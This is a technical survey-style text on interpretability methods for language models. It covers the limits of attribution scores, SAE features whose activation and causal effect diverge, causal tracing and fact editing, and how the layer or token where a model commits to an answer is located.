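Some scores can't be used to answer some questions, however they are tuned. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in the output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each unit, each unit gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients has both properties. Arora and colleagues summarise the result as showing that any such method can fail to beat random guessing about how a model responds to local changes.

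An invented example shows why. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 and a baseline of 0, and its part of the output is one of three functions:

| Function of the activation $x$ | Value at 0 | Value at 5 | Score | Change in output if $x$ falls to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4x$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| $\min(x, 2)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $\min(2x, 12-2x)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | +2 |

Given the two properties, the score must be 2 in every row, because it can depend only on the values at 0 and 5. Lowering the activation slightly can reduce the output, leave it unchanged or increase it, and the score can't be used to predict which.

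The scores can still be useful despite the theorem. In the example, they exactly predict the effect of setting the unit to its baseline. The correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 on reasoning text are also clearly better than guessing. The theorem shows that the two properties don't rule out such bad behavior, but it doesn't show that trained language models behave this way. Gradient × activation isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but its benchmark results show that it can still be inaccurate.

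Bilodeau and colleagues recommended "a method that directly optimizes the task", and Arora and colleagues present Matryoshka attribution as one. It is neither complete nor linear. Adding a constant to all its scores changes nothing, so their sum has no meaning, and a unit trained on its own would keep a score of zero. The reply is sound, but the method optimises only one task, which is keeping the top units and replacing the rest. Its scores only rank the units, so they can't predict how far the logit difference will move when someone slightly changes a single activation.

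### When the intervention changes

Rankings tend to be most accurate for the intervention that the influence scores assume. The benchmark replaces activations with values from a counterfactual prompt. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it assumed the same replacement, and a worse CMD of 0.29 when it assumed replacement with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the two replacements remove different information. The difference varied a lot, though, and was only 0.02 for Llama on hard science questions.

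The direction of patching also matters, even when effects are measured exactly. Arora and colleagues ranked whole components by patching them one at a time. Corrupting each component in the clean run gave an average CPR of about 1.15, while restoring each one in the corrupted run gave 0.28, roughly the same as a random order. One likely reason is that a restored component has little effect when everything around it still comes from the corrupted prompt.

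The methods disagree about head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, one of the name movers. Matryoshka attribution and other mask-learning methods rank it highly, while integrated gradients and even single interventions rank it near the bottom. In Munigety's experiments, however, restoring this head at the last token alone recovered about a third of the gap.

The ranking changed again when Arora and colleagues used zero ablation, setting the discarded units to zero instead of patching them with counterfactual values. Gradient methods that had done well under patching lost much of their advantage. A form of relevance propagation that also follows the routes through attention weights did much better than a sampled version of integrated gradients, though the two had been almost level for whole components under patching. Matryoshka attribution still performed well, but the researchers had retrained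 it with zeros.

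## Why can a strongly active feature matter little to the output?

The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. They studied the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The answer is "Sacramento", because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers in California. Their target was the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany", the most likely wrong capital that is a single token.

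The researchers ablated every active feature, one at a time, and computed gradient × activation for each. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would take to find the answer. Gradient × activation ranked the same five highest, in a slightly different order.

Ranking features by activation would have missed most of those that strongly affected the output. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th, and a feature for Los Angeles area codes 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest gradient × activation.

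The California feature added less to the residual stream than 96 other features. Arbitrary scaling can't explain its low rank, because the researchers had already multiplied each activation by the length of the feature's output vector.

Another of their prompts suggests what the most active features respond to. The prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", with "sad" and "happy" as the candidate answers. Several of the most active features responded to the start-of-text token. Massive activations may be the reason, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that they can also distort rankings by ablation effect. The next three features were for wanting to be alone, the word "be" and the word "alone". The two features with the largest effects on the answer were the one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, which was not among the most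 active features.

Templeton and colleagues warn that the Kobe Bryant prompt is "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With other baseline tokens, both ablation and gradient × activation picked out vaguer features related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, the researchers found mostly features for the input words or the output. The example is good evidence that the two rankings can differ greatly, but not that they usually differ this much.

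### Removing the most active features

In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap across many prompts. They used only the questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 9 in two ways, by average activation over the prompt and by average gradient × activation, then set the top features to zero at every token. The table shows how many answers were still exactly right.

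| Features removed | Chosen by activation | Chosen by gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 92% | 51% |
| 20 | 85% | 39% |
| 30 | 75% | 38% |
| About 51 | 53% | 31% |

The gap was even larger deeper in the model, at layer 20. When the researchers removed half as many features as were active at the last token, 74% of answers stayed the same if they chose features by activation, but only 9% did if they chose by gradient × activation. The gap was smaller in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where 80% and 58% of answers, respectively, stayed the same after the researchers removed ten features.

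The comparison favours gradient × activation in one respect, because its ranking included only features with positive scores, which support the answer. A ranking by activation also includes features that oppose the answer, and removing those can offset the effect of removing features that support it.

Averaging over the prompt also matters, because a feature that is moderately active throughout a 120-word passage will outrank one that is very active at a single crucial word. When Shu and colleagues compared different questions about the same passage, about 90% of the top 51 features by activation were the same, but only 50% of the top 51 by gradient × activation. The most influential features depended much more on the question than the most active ones did, which mainly reflected the passage.

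### Features for single names

Munigety ran a related test on the indirect-object task, using a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream at the last token. For each of 16 names, at least one feature had an average activation of 30 to 52 when that name was the right answer, but no more than 7 when it was the repeated name. By the usual standard, these would count as features for a particular answer, such as "the answer is Mary".

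Ablating one of the ten most selective features lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 out of 3.8 on prompts where its name was the answer, and hardly changed it on other prompts. Removing fifteen selective features at once lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the right name still had the higher logit on 98% of prompts.

Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways, which is plausible given the earlier evidence on redundancy and self-repair. But removing all fifteen features is a weaker test than it sounds, because each feature responds to only one name. Most of them should be nearly inactive on any given prompt, so the removal probably takes away only one or two strongly active features at a time.

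Munigety also compared ten features by selectivity, meaning a feature's average activation when its name was the answer divided by its average when the name was repeated. More selective features tended to have smaller effects when ablated (a correlation of −0.56). The feature for "Sid" had a selectivity of 322 and an effect of 0.34, while the one for "Jane" had a selectivity of 19 and an effect of 1.16.

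Ten features are too few to tell whether this relationship is positive or negative, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to +0.11. The least selective feature, for "Dan", also had a small effect (0.41). Selectivity also differs from activation size, because the ratio becomes huge whenever the denominator is close to zero. We can conclude that a high selectivity ratio is no evidence of a large effect.

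Munigety got clearer evidence by rewriting the prompts in the form "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a drink to". The ten features were still strongly active, but the average effect of ablating one fell by more than half. For "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

### Features with the wrong label

A feature can also matter less than expected because its label misdescribes what it detects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web text. Researchers have often called these "reasoning features". But step-by-step solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that detects such words would also be more active on them.

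To check, Ma and colleagues took short passages that contained no reasoning and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature. They did this for 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active. These figures include small increases and count each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of features had a large increase.

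The researchers then sampled 248 features that had not responded to inserted tokens. For each feature, a language model wrote passages that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways meant to leave it inactive. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The standard was strict because a single feature had to track reasoning however it was worded. The results don't rule out that many features represent reasoning together.

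These tests measure what activates a feature, not how it affects the output. In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues strongly amplified three of the features in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on hard science questions fell from 38% to 14%, 20% or 33%, depending on the feature. At least two of the features could change the output a great deal, but amplifying them didn't improve the model's reasoning.

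### Four ways to have no effect

Even a correctly labelled feature can be strongly active and have no effect on the chosen target. Suppose features $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ all have an activation of 2, and the logits of the two candidate answers are

$$\text{Paris} = 3B + 3C - 3S + 3DP, \qquad \text{Rome} = 3B$$

Here $S$ is a later feature that always takes the same value as $C$, and $P$ is another feature, which is inactive on this prompt. Removing any one of the four leaves the logit difference unchanged, and gradient × activation is zero for each. A different follow-up test exposes each cause:

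| Feature | Why removing it changes nothing | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| A | No later component reads it | Change $A$ by a large amount: neither logit moves |
| B | It raises both logits by 6 | Record the logits separately: both fall by 6 |
| C | $S$ cancels its effect | Remove $C$ but hold $S$ at 2: the difference falls by 6 |
| D | It needs $P$, which is zero | Set $P$ to 1 and then remove $D$: the difference falls by 6 |

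Saturation, which we met in the section on gradients, can have the same result for small changes.

### No later component reads the feature

A feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and this vector can affect the output only if later layers respond to its direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* measures this as one of three factors. If we move an activation slightly along a direction $v$, the probability of the tokens that express a concept changes by approximately

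$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

The vector $Jv$ lists how much each token's logit changes, and $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation are computed over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the direction changes the output, and it is zero for a feature like $A$.

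In four models with seven to nine billion parameters, the effective number of directions with high capacity was between 23 and 47, or about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. The other directions have a small effect. Directions that linear probes learned for detecting concepts had only 38% more capacity than random ones. When capacity was low and the other two factors were high, interventions promoted the concept 84% less than when all three were high.

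A feature may also affect the output at a later token than the one we are studying. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) separates a feature's direct influence from its "pre-cached" influence, which comes from being useful for later predictions. In the prompt "The capital of France is", a feature at the token "France" could be irrelevant to predicting the word after "France" but essential to predicting the word after "is".

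### The feature moves both answers equally

Feature $B$ changes the output but not the logit difference, like the components in the first section that favour city names in general. Whether such a feature counts as important depends on the comparison. Templeton and colleagues saw something similar when they changed the question to "The biggest rival of the team for which Kobe Bryant played basketball is the", where the expected answer is "Boston". The features for Bryant and the Lakers still had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect.

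The correlation in the formula above, called alignment, measures whether a direction favours the right tokens. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* tests a direction for "green" by adding it at one token at a time in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final token had the highest capacity, but the direction's alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". By the formula, adding the direction at the earlier word therefore had 3.2 times as much effect on the probability of "green" as adding it at the final token. With low alignment, a direction can make its own concept less likely.

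The remaining factor, responsiveness, matters only when the target is a probability. It is low when the concept's tokens already have almost none or nearly all of the probability. Low responsiveness reduced the effect by 95%.

### Another feature cancels it

In the example, removing $C$ has no effect because $S$ disappears along with it. Suppose instead that a feature $T$, which does not depend on $C$, cancels it by subtracting 6 from the logit of "Paris". Removing $C$ alone now lowers the logit difference by 6, removing $T$ alone raises it by 6, and removing both changes nothing.

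Testing single features therefore misses $C$ when the opposing feature depends on $C$, and testing groups can miss $C$ when the opposing feature is independent of it. The first case occurs in real models such as Pythia-12B, where some neurons had direct effects much larger than their total effects.

### The feature needs a partner

Feature $D$ has an effect only when $P$ is active too. Attention works this way because a head's attention score is the product of a query and a key. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports an example in a small four-layer model.

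Their method splits up the model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A component's activation is $\lVert u_c \rVert\,(v_c \cdot x)$ for an input vector $x$, which is the size of what it writes, with a sign. Ignoring the distance between the tokens, a query component and a key component together add

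$$a_q\, a_k \cos(u_q, u_k)$$

to the attention score, where $a_q$ and $a_k$ are their activations. If the query component has an activation of 6 and the cosine is 0.5, a key component with an activation of 4 makes the contribution 12. If the key component is inactive, the contribution is zero however active the query component is.

One query component in the second layer is strongly active on many copula verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems", which link a subject to a description. It usually matters in phrases like "it is" and "there was", but usually not after personal pronouns such as "she" and "they". The researchers traced this to two key components. One is active on "it", and the other mainly on "there", though also on "here" and "it". In "she is", neither key component is active, so the query component's large activation has no key activation to multiply.

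But the query component doesn't check the grammar, so it can also match an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, which may explain some of the exceptions. The researchers found the pattern by reading example texts and don't report how often it holds.

### A learned importance value

Bushnaq and colleagues called this component "important" based on the predictions of a second network, not on ablating the component on each text. They trained this network to predict an importance value between 0 and 1 for every component at every token. A value of 0 means the component should be removable, fully or partly, without changing the model's output, and a value of 1 means it has to stay.

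Training works roughly as follows:

1. The second network predicts an importance value $g$ for each component.
2. Each component gets a multiplier between $g$ and 1, so a component with $g = 1$ stays as it is and one with $g = 0$ can take any value from fully removed to intact.
3. The model runs with these multipliers, and training penalises any change in its output probabilities.
4. A further penalty pushes the importance values toward zero.

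The multipliers in step 2 are chosen partly at random and partly by an optimiser that searches for the combination that damages the output most. The same training also shapes the components. On average, about 205 of roughly 10,000 components in use had an importance above zero at a given token.

A single ablation measures the effect of removing one component while everything else stays in place. The importance value predicts whether a component is safe to remove in any combination with other unimportant components. For example, the independent features $C$ and $T$ cancel each other, so removing both does no harm, but removing only one does. Both therefore need an importance of 1. When two components are redundant and either is enough, ablating either one alone has no effect, but one still needs an importance of 1, while the other can have 0.

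The importance value also has no sign and covers the whole output, so it can't show whether a component favours "Paris" over "Rome". It is a prediction, and it can be wrong. When the adversarial search ran for 20 steps, the KL divergence between the model's original and altered probabilities was 0.8. With 160 steps it was 25, so removing supposedly unimportant components had ruined the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but values near zero don't guarantee that every combination of components is safe to remove. Their model has only 67 million parameters, so we don't know how well the method works at larger scales.

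### The effect changes with the prompt

A feature's effect on the output depends on the other features that reinforce or oppose it and on the candidate answers, all of which vary from prompt to prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, each on many prompts where it was active, and recorded how all the logits changed each time. Few features had an effect in one consistent direction.

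Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that shared some structure, though usually along several directions. Features involved in copying words or applying rules from the prompt mostly had scattered effects. This makes sense because a feature that helps the model copy a word raises a different logit for each word. Such a feature could look useless if measured by its average effect on any one token.

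### Weak activations with large effects

A weakly active feature can also matter a lot to the output. The California feature ranked only 97th by activation, but it had one of the five largest effects on the choice between "Sacramento" and "Albany". It added little to the residual stream, but later layers must have responded strongly to its direction.

How often a feature is active is also a poor guide to its causal importance. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared 20 sparse autoencoders of four types. In three types, rarely active features were more likely to be causally important, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.70. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features active at each token, had a correlation of +0.74. The paper attributes this exception to that autoencoder's design, which links how often a feature is active to how strongly it is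 active.

We can also miss influential features if we judge them by the texts that activate them most. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in Gemma 2 models two scores, both based on the tokens that a feature's output vector promotes according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are also promoted tokens. The output score measures how much more likely the promoted tokens become when the researchers greatly amplify the feature on a neutral prompt.

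Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the model, and output scores were high in the last third. A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair" but an input score of zero, meaning that none of the tokens that activated it most were words it promotes. At a suitable strength, the feature made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

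By contrast, a feature in layer 8 was strongly active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

These are the effects of amplifying a feature, which can differ from the effects of removing it at its natural strength. They still matter when choosing features for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations. On a steering benchmark, using only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55.

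### What high activation is good for

High activation is still useful for finding out what a feature detects. Templeton and colleagues looked at the features most active on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge". The most active feature was for the bridge itself, followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", names of particular bridges, and landmarks. This list is a good description of what the model represents at that word, regardless of which features affect the next word.

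A feature can also detect a concept more reliably than it affects the output. Munigety's name features perfectly separated prompts where their name was the answer from prompts where it didn't appear, even after the rewording that halved their effects. They would work well for monitoring which name the model is about to predict, but poorly for suppressing that name.

The label still has to be based on more than a list of strongly activating texts, as the supposed reasoning features show. Templeton and colleagues often used several prompts about a concept and discarded features that were also active on unrelated prompts. This was especially important for images, where some features were active on almost everything. After they excluded features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the one for the bridge.

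## Where in the model is a decision formed?

Researchers often want a location rather than a list of scores, such as the layer at which a model settled on "Paris". But "where" can mean at least four things:

- Where the answer can first be decoded. This is the first layer at which a readout gives the answer. The readout may be the logit lens or a probe, a small classifier trained on activations.
- Where it stops changing. From this layer on, the readout never switches to another answer.
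- Where intervening changes it. These are the layers and tokens at which replacing an activation changes the output.
- Where it is written to the output. These are the layers with the largest direct contributions to the logit difference.

All four can differ on a single prompt. Suppose a ten-layer model processes "The capital of France is", and a head in layer 7 copies the looked-up capital from the "France" column to the "is" column. The table gives invented values for the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", ignoring normalisation. The table's last two columns show the model's output after we swap in the residual vector from the Italy prompt, for which the difference is −4.

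| After layer | Written by this layer at "is" | Logit lens at "is" | Swapping the vector at "France" | Swapping the vector at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | −8 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.5 | −8 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −8 |
| 8 | +1 | 0.5 | 0 | −8 |
| 9 | +3 | 3.5 | 0 | −8 |
| 10 | +0.5 | 4 | 0 | −8 |

"Paris" first leads at layer 5 and stays ahead from layer 8 onward, and layer 9 adds most of its lead. The effective place to intervene moves from one column to the other at layer 7. One could argue that the decision formed at any of these layers.

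The lead "Paris" has at layer 5 is also a coincidence. At that depth the "is" column contains no information about the country, so the lens would favour "Paris" on the Italy prompt too. Running the same readout on a matched prompt with a different answer reveals such coincidental leads.

### Four locations in real models

*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the tuned lens to a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens to find the first layer at which the correct next token ranks top. "Lincoln" after "Abraham" ranked top at layer 0, the first layer. On another prompt, "moon" overtook "planet" only at layer 10, and on a prompt about the speed of light, "second" reached the top at layer 11.

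The paper calls this first layer "lock-in", but the top-ranked token can still change in later layers. In the paper's results, the correct token ranked top at some layer for 47% of tokens but was the final prediction for only 39%, so about one in six of the tokens that the lens got right at some layer had lost the top rank by the end. *PatchLens* also warns that this can happen, and adds that information the model relies on may never show up as a top-ranked token.

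*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared several locations in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles audio and images as well as text, on a task that involved expressing an emotion. Steering worked best at layer 19, and a linear probe for the emotion reached 95% of its peak accuracy at layer 20. The word for the emotion typically entered the logit lens's top 50 at layer 23, and the probe was most accurate at layer 27. The one-layer gap between 19 and 20 is too small to mean much, but choosing the steering layer by peak probe accuracy would have led to layer 27, eight layers above the best one for steering.

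Neurons that influence an answer can also lie well below the layers where the answer becomes readable. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) studied models that classify whether a speaker is cognitively impaired from recorded speech. The logit lens could decode the answer well only from about two thirds of the way up the model, and 77% to 92% of the neurons selected for their causal influence were below that depth.

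### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known attempt to locate a decision is causal tracing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Meng, Bau and colleagues. They used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored one activation at a time to its value from the run without noise and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered.

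Two sites stood out in this 48-layer model. The "early site" was at the subject's last token, in the lower and middle layers, where feed-forward blocks mattered most. The "late site" was at the prompt's last token, in higher layers, where attention mattered most. Noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one residual vector, at layer 15 of the early site, brought back 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks recall facts at the subject's last token and that attention later carries them to the end of the prompt. They then changed individual facts by editing the weights of one feed-forward block in the early site's range, which seemed to confirm the location.

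*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether successful edits confirm tracing results. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layer with the largest tracing effect. It didn't in GPT-J, where the choice of layer strongly affected whether an edit succeeded, but the tracing result for the particular fact barely helped predict success. Even for a variant of editing designed to resemble tracing, adding the tracing result to the layer number explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success.

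One reply is that the two procedures test different things. Tracing restores an activation, while editing changes what a block will write from then on. A block that normally plays no part in recalling a fact can still be trained to write a new answer into the residual stream, and later layers will use it. In the table above, swapping the vector at "France" has its full effect whether the swap is made after layer 5 or after layer 6, regardless of which layer looked up the capital.

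Another explanation is that tracing measured the wrong components. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues looked for the components that retrieve a fact, rather than those with the largest effect on the output. Edits restricted to the retrieval components held up better when the researchers changed the question format or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. Localisation can therefore help with editing, at least when the edit needs to last.

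A successful edit at one location is poor evidence that the model normally does the relevant computation there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model.

This dispute has weakened the claim about storage most. Even the concentration at the subject's last token depends partly on the output measure, as we saw in the first section. The dispute has done less to weaken the broader claim that information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt partway through the layers.

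### What the second half of the layers does

If attention moves information to later tokens partway through the model, the layers above that point should matter less for those tokens. Csordás and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 70B. They chose a position in the text, skipped one layer at that position and every earlier position, and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. As we saw earlier, late layers still matter for the current prediction.

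The logit lens predictions changed at about the same depth. From the middle of the model onward, they steadily approached the model's final predictions, and their five most likely tokens increasingly matched the model's own top five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the current prediction rather than computing results for later use.

They also replaced the residual vector of one token at one layer with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, this disrupted the answer when done at layers up to roughly the middle of the model, but had hardly any effect at later layers. The result on a two-step factual question was less clear, but it also showed little use of earlier tokens in the second half of the layers.

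The average depth of the influential layers didn't increase with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of reasoning steps in a question, although we might expect harder problems to shift computation into higher layers. Both comparisons used 20 examples at each level.

The exact boundary may differ for text other than mathematics problems, and the pattern may come from training rather than architecture. Small transformers trained from scratch used more of their layers when they had to predict only the answers instead of both the questions and the answers.

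### A clear encoding with little effect

Probes can point to the wrong layer even when they work perfectly. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents the size of numbers by recording its activations for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and comparing the distances between those activations. In the upper layers, the distances closely followed the differences between the numbers' logarithms, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200.

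Cacioli then looked for the layer where this encoding affects comparisons. The task was to choose the larger of two expressions, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", and the model was right 79% of the time. At each layer, Cacioli fitted a direction for magnitude, shifted the activations along it, and compared the change in the answer's probability with the change from shifting them along random directions.

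| | Layer 5 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|
| How clearly distances reflect magnitude | Modestly | Most clearly |
| Effect relative to random directions | 4.07 times | 1.22 times |
| Larger shifts have larger effects | Yes | No |

The effect at layer 5 was specific but small, at 2.8 percentage points. For layer 23, the paper gives a change of 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another. Only the 1.1 figure fits the reported ratio, since random directions changed the probability by 0.9 points.

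The upper layers may still use magnitude despite this result. With only 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, a linear fit is perfect at every layer, so many different directions would have fitted equally well. The model may also use magnitude nonlinearly at layer 23. Or attention may already have carried the number to the end of the prompt by then, so changing the number's own token would come too late to affect the output. The contrast in specificity was much smaller in Mistral-7B, with ratios of 2.85 at layer 13 and 2.29 at layer 22.

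### Grammatical number from noun to verb

We can follow a piece of information through the model instead of looking for one decisive layer. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, did this for the choice between singular and plural verbs. A prompt such as "The dogs that the cat sees" needs a plural verb next, because the subject is "dogs". They mainly studied Pythia-70M, which has only six layers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention and feed-forward block.

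In the expected sequence, the subject noun's column contains a feature for its number. An attention head at the final token attends to the subject and copies that information to its own column. The block's output then includes a feature for producing a verb of the right number, which raises the logits of the matching verb forms.

The outcome measure combined the log probability ratios of 367 verb pairs, such as "is" and "are", because a single pair would also have picked up features for tense or the verb's meaning.

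One feature in the first feed-forward block marked plural nouns. When Solinsky and Pakhomov swapped its value between matched singular and plural prompts, the model's preference for singular or plural verbs changed, and so did a feature for plural verbs in the last layer's attention output at the final token. The path therefore ran from the first layer at an earlier token to the last layer at the final token, and no single combination of layer and token contained the whole decision.

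Removing the plural feature from Pythia-70M made it choose singular verbs more reliably than adding the feature made it choose plural ones. Features for singular nouns had weaker effects. The model seems to mark the plural and use the singular as the default. Tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

Another feature shows that an intervention can change a model's output without revealing how the model normally produces it. When the researchers switched on a feature in the fifth layer at the final token, the model strongly favoured plural verbs. But in ordinary runs on sentences like the one about dogs, the feature tracked whether "cat", the noun inside the clause, was singular or plural, so the model could not have been using it to match the verb to "dogs". The researchers therefore also checked that a feature's natural values differ between prompts that need singular verbs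 and prompts that need plural ones.

Gradients also missed part of the mechanism. A search of the 60 interventions with the strongest gradients found three plural-noun features for one type of sentence but only one of them for another. Full-sized interventions showed that the other two also had strong effects in the second type.

### Commitment over many tokens

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the decision also has a location in the text: the token at which the model's preference became stable. Simply letting the model continue from an earlier token won't help us find this point if it always picks the most likely next token, because it will write the same continuation again.

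Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, instead measured how strongly the model preferred each possible answer at every token on the way. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text so far})$$

where each probability covers a fixed list of complete phrases that express the answer. They define three quantities:

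1. Answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the text.
2. Commitment time is the first earlier token at which $\delta_t$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, with no later switch to the other answer. A score of 2 corresponds to a preference of 88% to 12%.
3. Lead is onset minus commitment time.

Suppose the scores at seven successive tokens are 0.4, 2.6, −0.7, 1.1, 2.3, 1.6 and 3.0, and the model writes "yes" at the eighth. Commitment comes at the fifth token, so the lead is three tokens. The second token doesn't count because the preference switched to "no" at the third. The dip to 1.6 at the sixth token doesn't matter because "yes" was still ahead.

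The researchers asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to fill in a five-line template and give its verdict in the last line. In three versions of the task, the model had to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even, and in a fourth, whether one sum is larger than another.

| Task | Correct | Mean answer onset (token) | Mean lead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sum | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 |
| Even sum, reworded template | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 |
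| Even sum, "affirmative" or "negative" | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 |
| Larger sum | 84% | 36.6 | 31.1 |

Part of the lead is unsurprising because the even-sum template states whether the total is "even" or "odd" in the line before the verdict, and the program doesn't count this as an answer. The distribution of leads was also skewed. In the first version, the median lead was only 10 tokens, and the preference switched sides about four times on average before the verdict.

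On the larger-sum task, the model committed to an answer around the fifth or sixth token on average, before it could have written out most of the calculation. It also committed early to wrong answers, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens in eight incorrect responses. The score therefore predicts which answer the model will give but not whether that answer is correct.

We can only determine commitment time once the text is complete, because we have to know that the preference doesn't switch later. It also doesn't show that the text after that point was useless, or which activations caused the preference.

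Zhang and colleagues could read the score from the model's activations best at layers 20–22 of 36. Steering had the clearest effect at layer 24, but even the strongest version moved the score by only 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.6. It changed none of the final answers in a small test. The attention heads from which the score was easiest to read were no better targets than random heads.

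Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied longer reasoning in nine models on seven benchmarks. They counted a model as committed at the end of a reasoning step if the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30%. On 62% of steps, this measure agreed with whether the answer had already appeared in the text. In the most common type of mismatch, 58% of those detected, the text continued after the probability had settled.

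They then tested whether such text affected the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut the reasoning off at one of these steps than when they cut it off at a random step. Replacing the step's text barely changed accuracy. Both results suggest that much of this text had little effect on the answer. But the measure tracks only the correct answer, so it would not detect that a model had settled on a wrong one.

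### Why studies disagree about depth

Li and colleagues also found that the correct answer's probability stayed close to chance in early layers, rose through the middle, and often jumped near the end. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, reported a much earlier onset. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 24-layer model, a question and two documents with conflicting answers, and tried to find out when it chose between them. Over 30 questions, three readouts gave three different median onsets:

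- Layer 4.5 for the logit lens difference between the first tokens of the two answers.
- Layer 11 for a score based on selected feed-forward neurons.
- Layer 15 for a score based only on attention.

With the same model and questions, changing the readout moved the onset from 19% to 63% of the model's depth. The middle figure partly reflects how the researchers built the score. Most of the neurons they selected are in layers 11–14, so the combined score could hardly become strong much earlier.

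The logit lens is biased toward particular tokens, so the earliest figure needs a control. Swapping the answers between the two documents would show whether the early preference follows a document or just a token.

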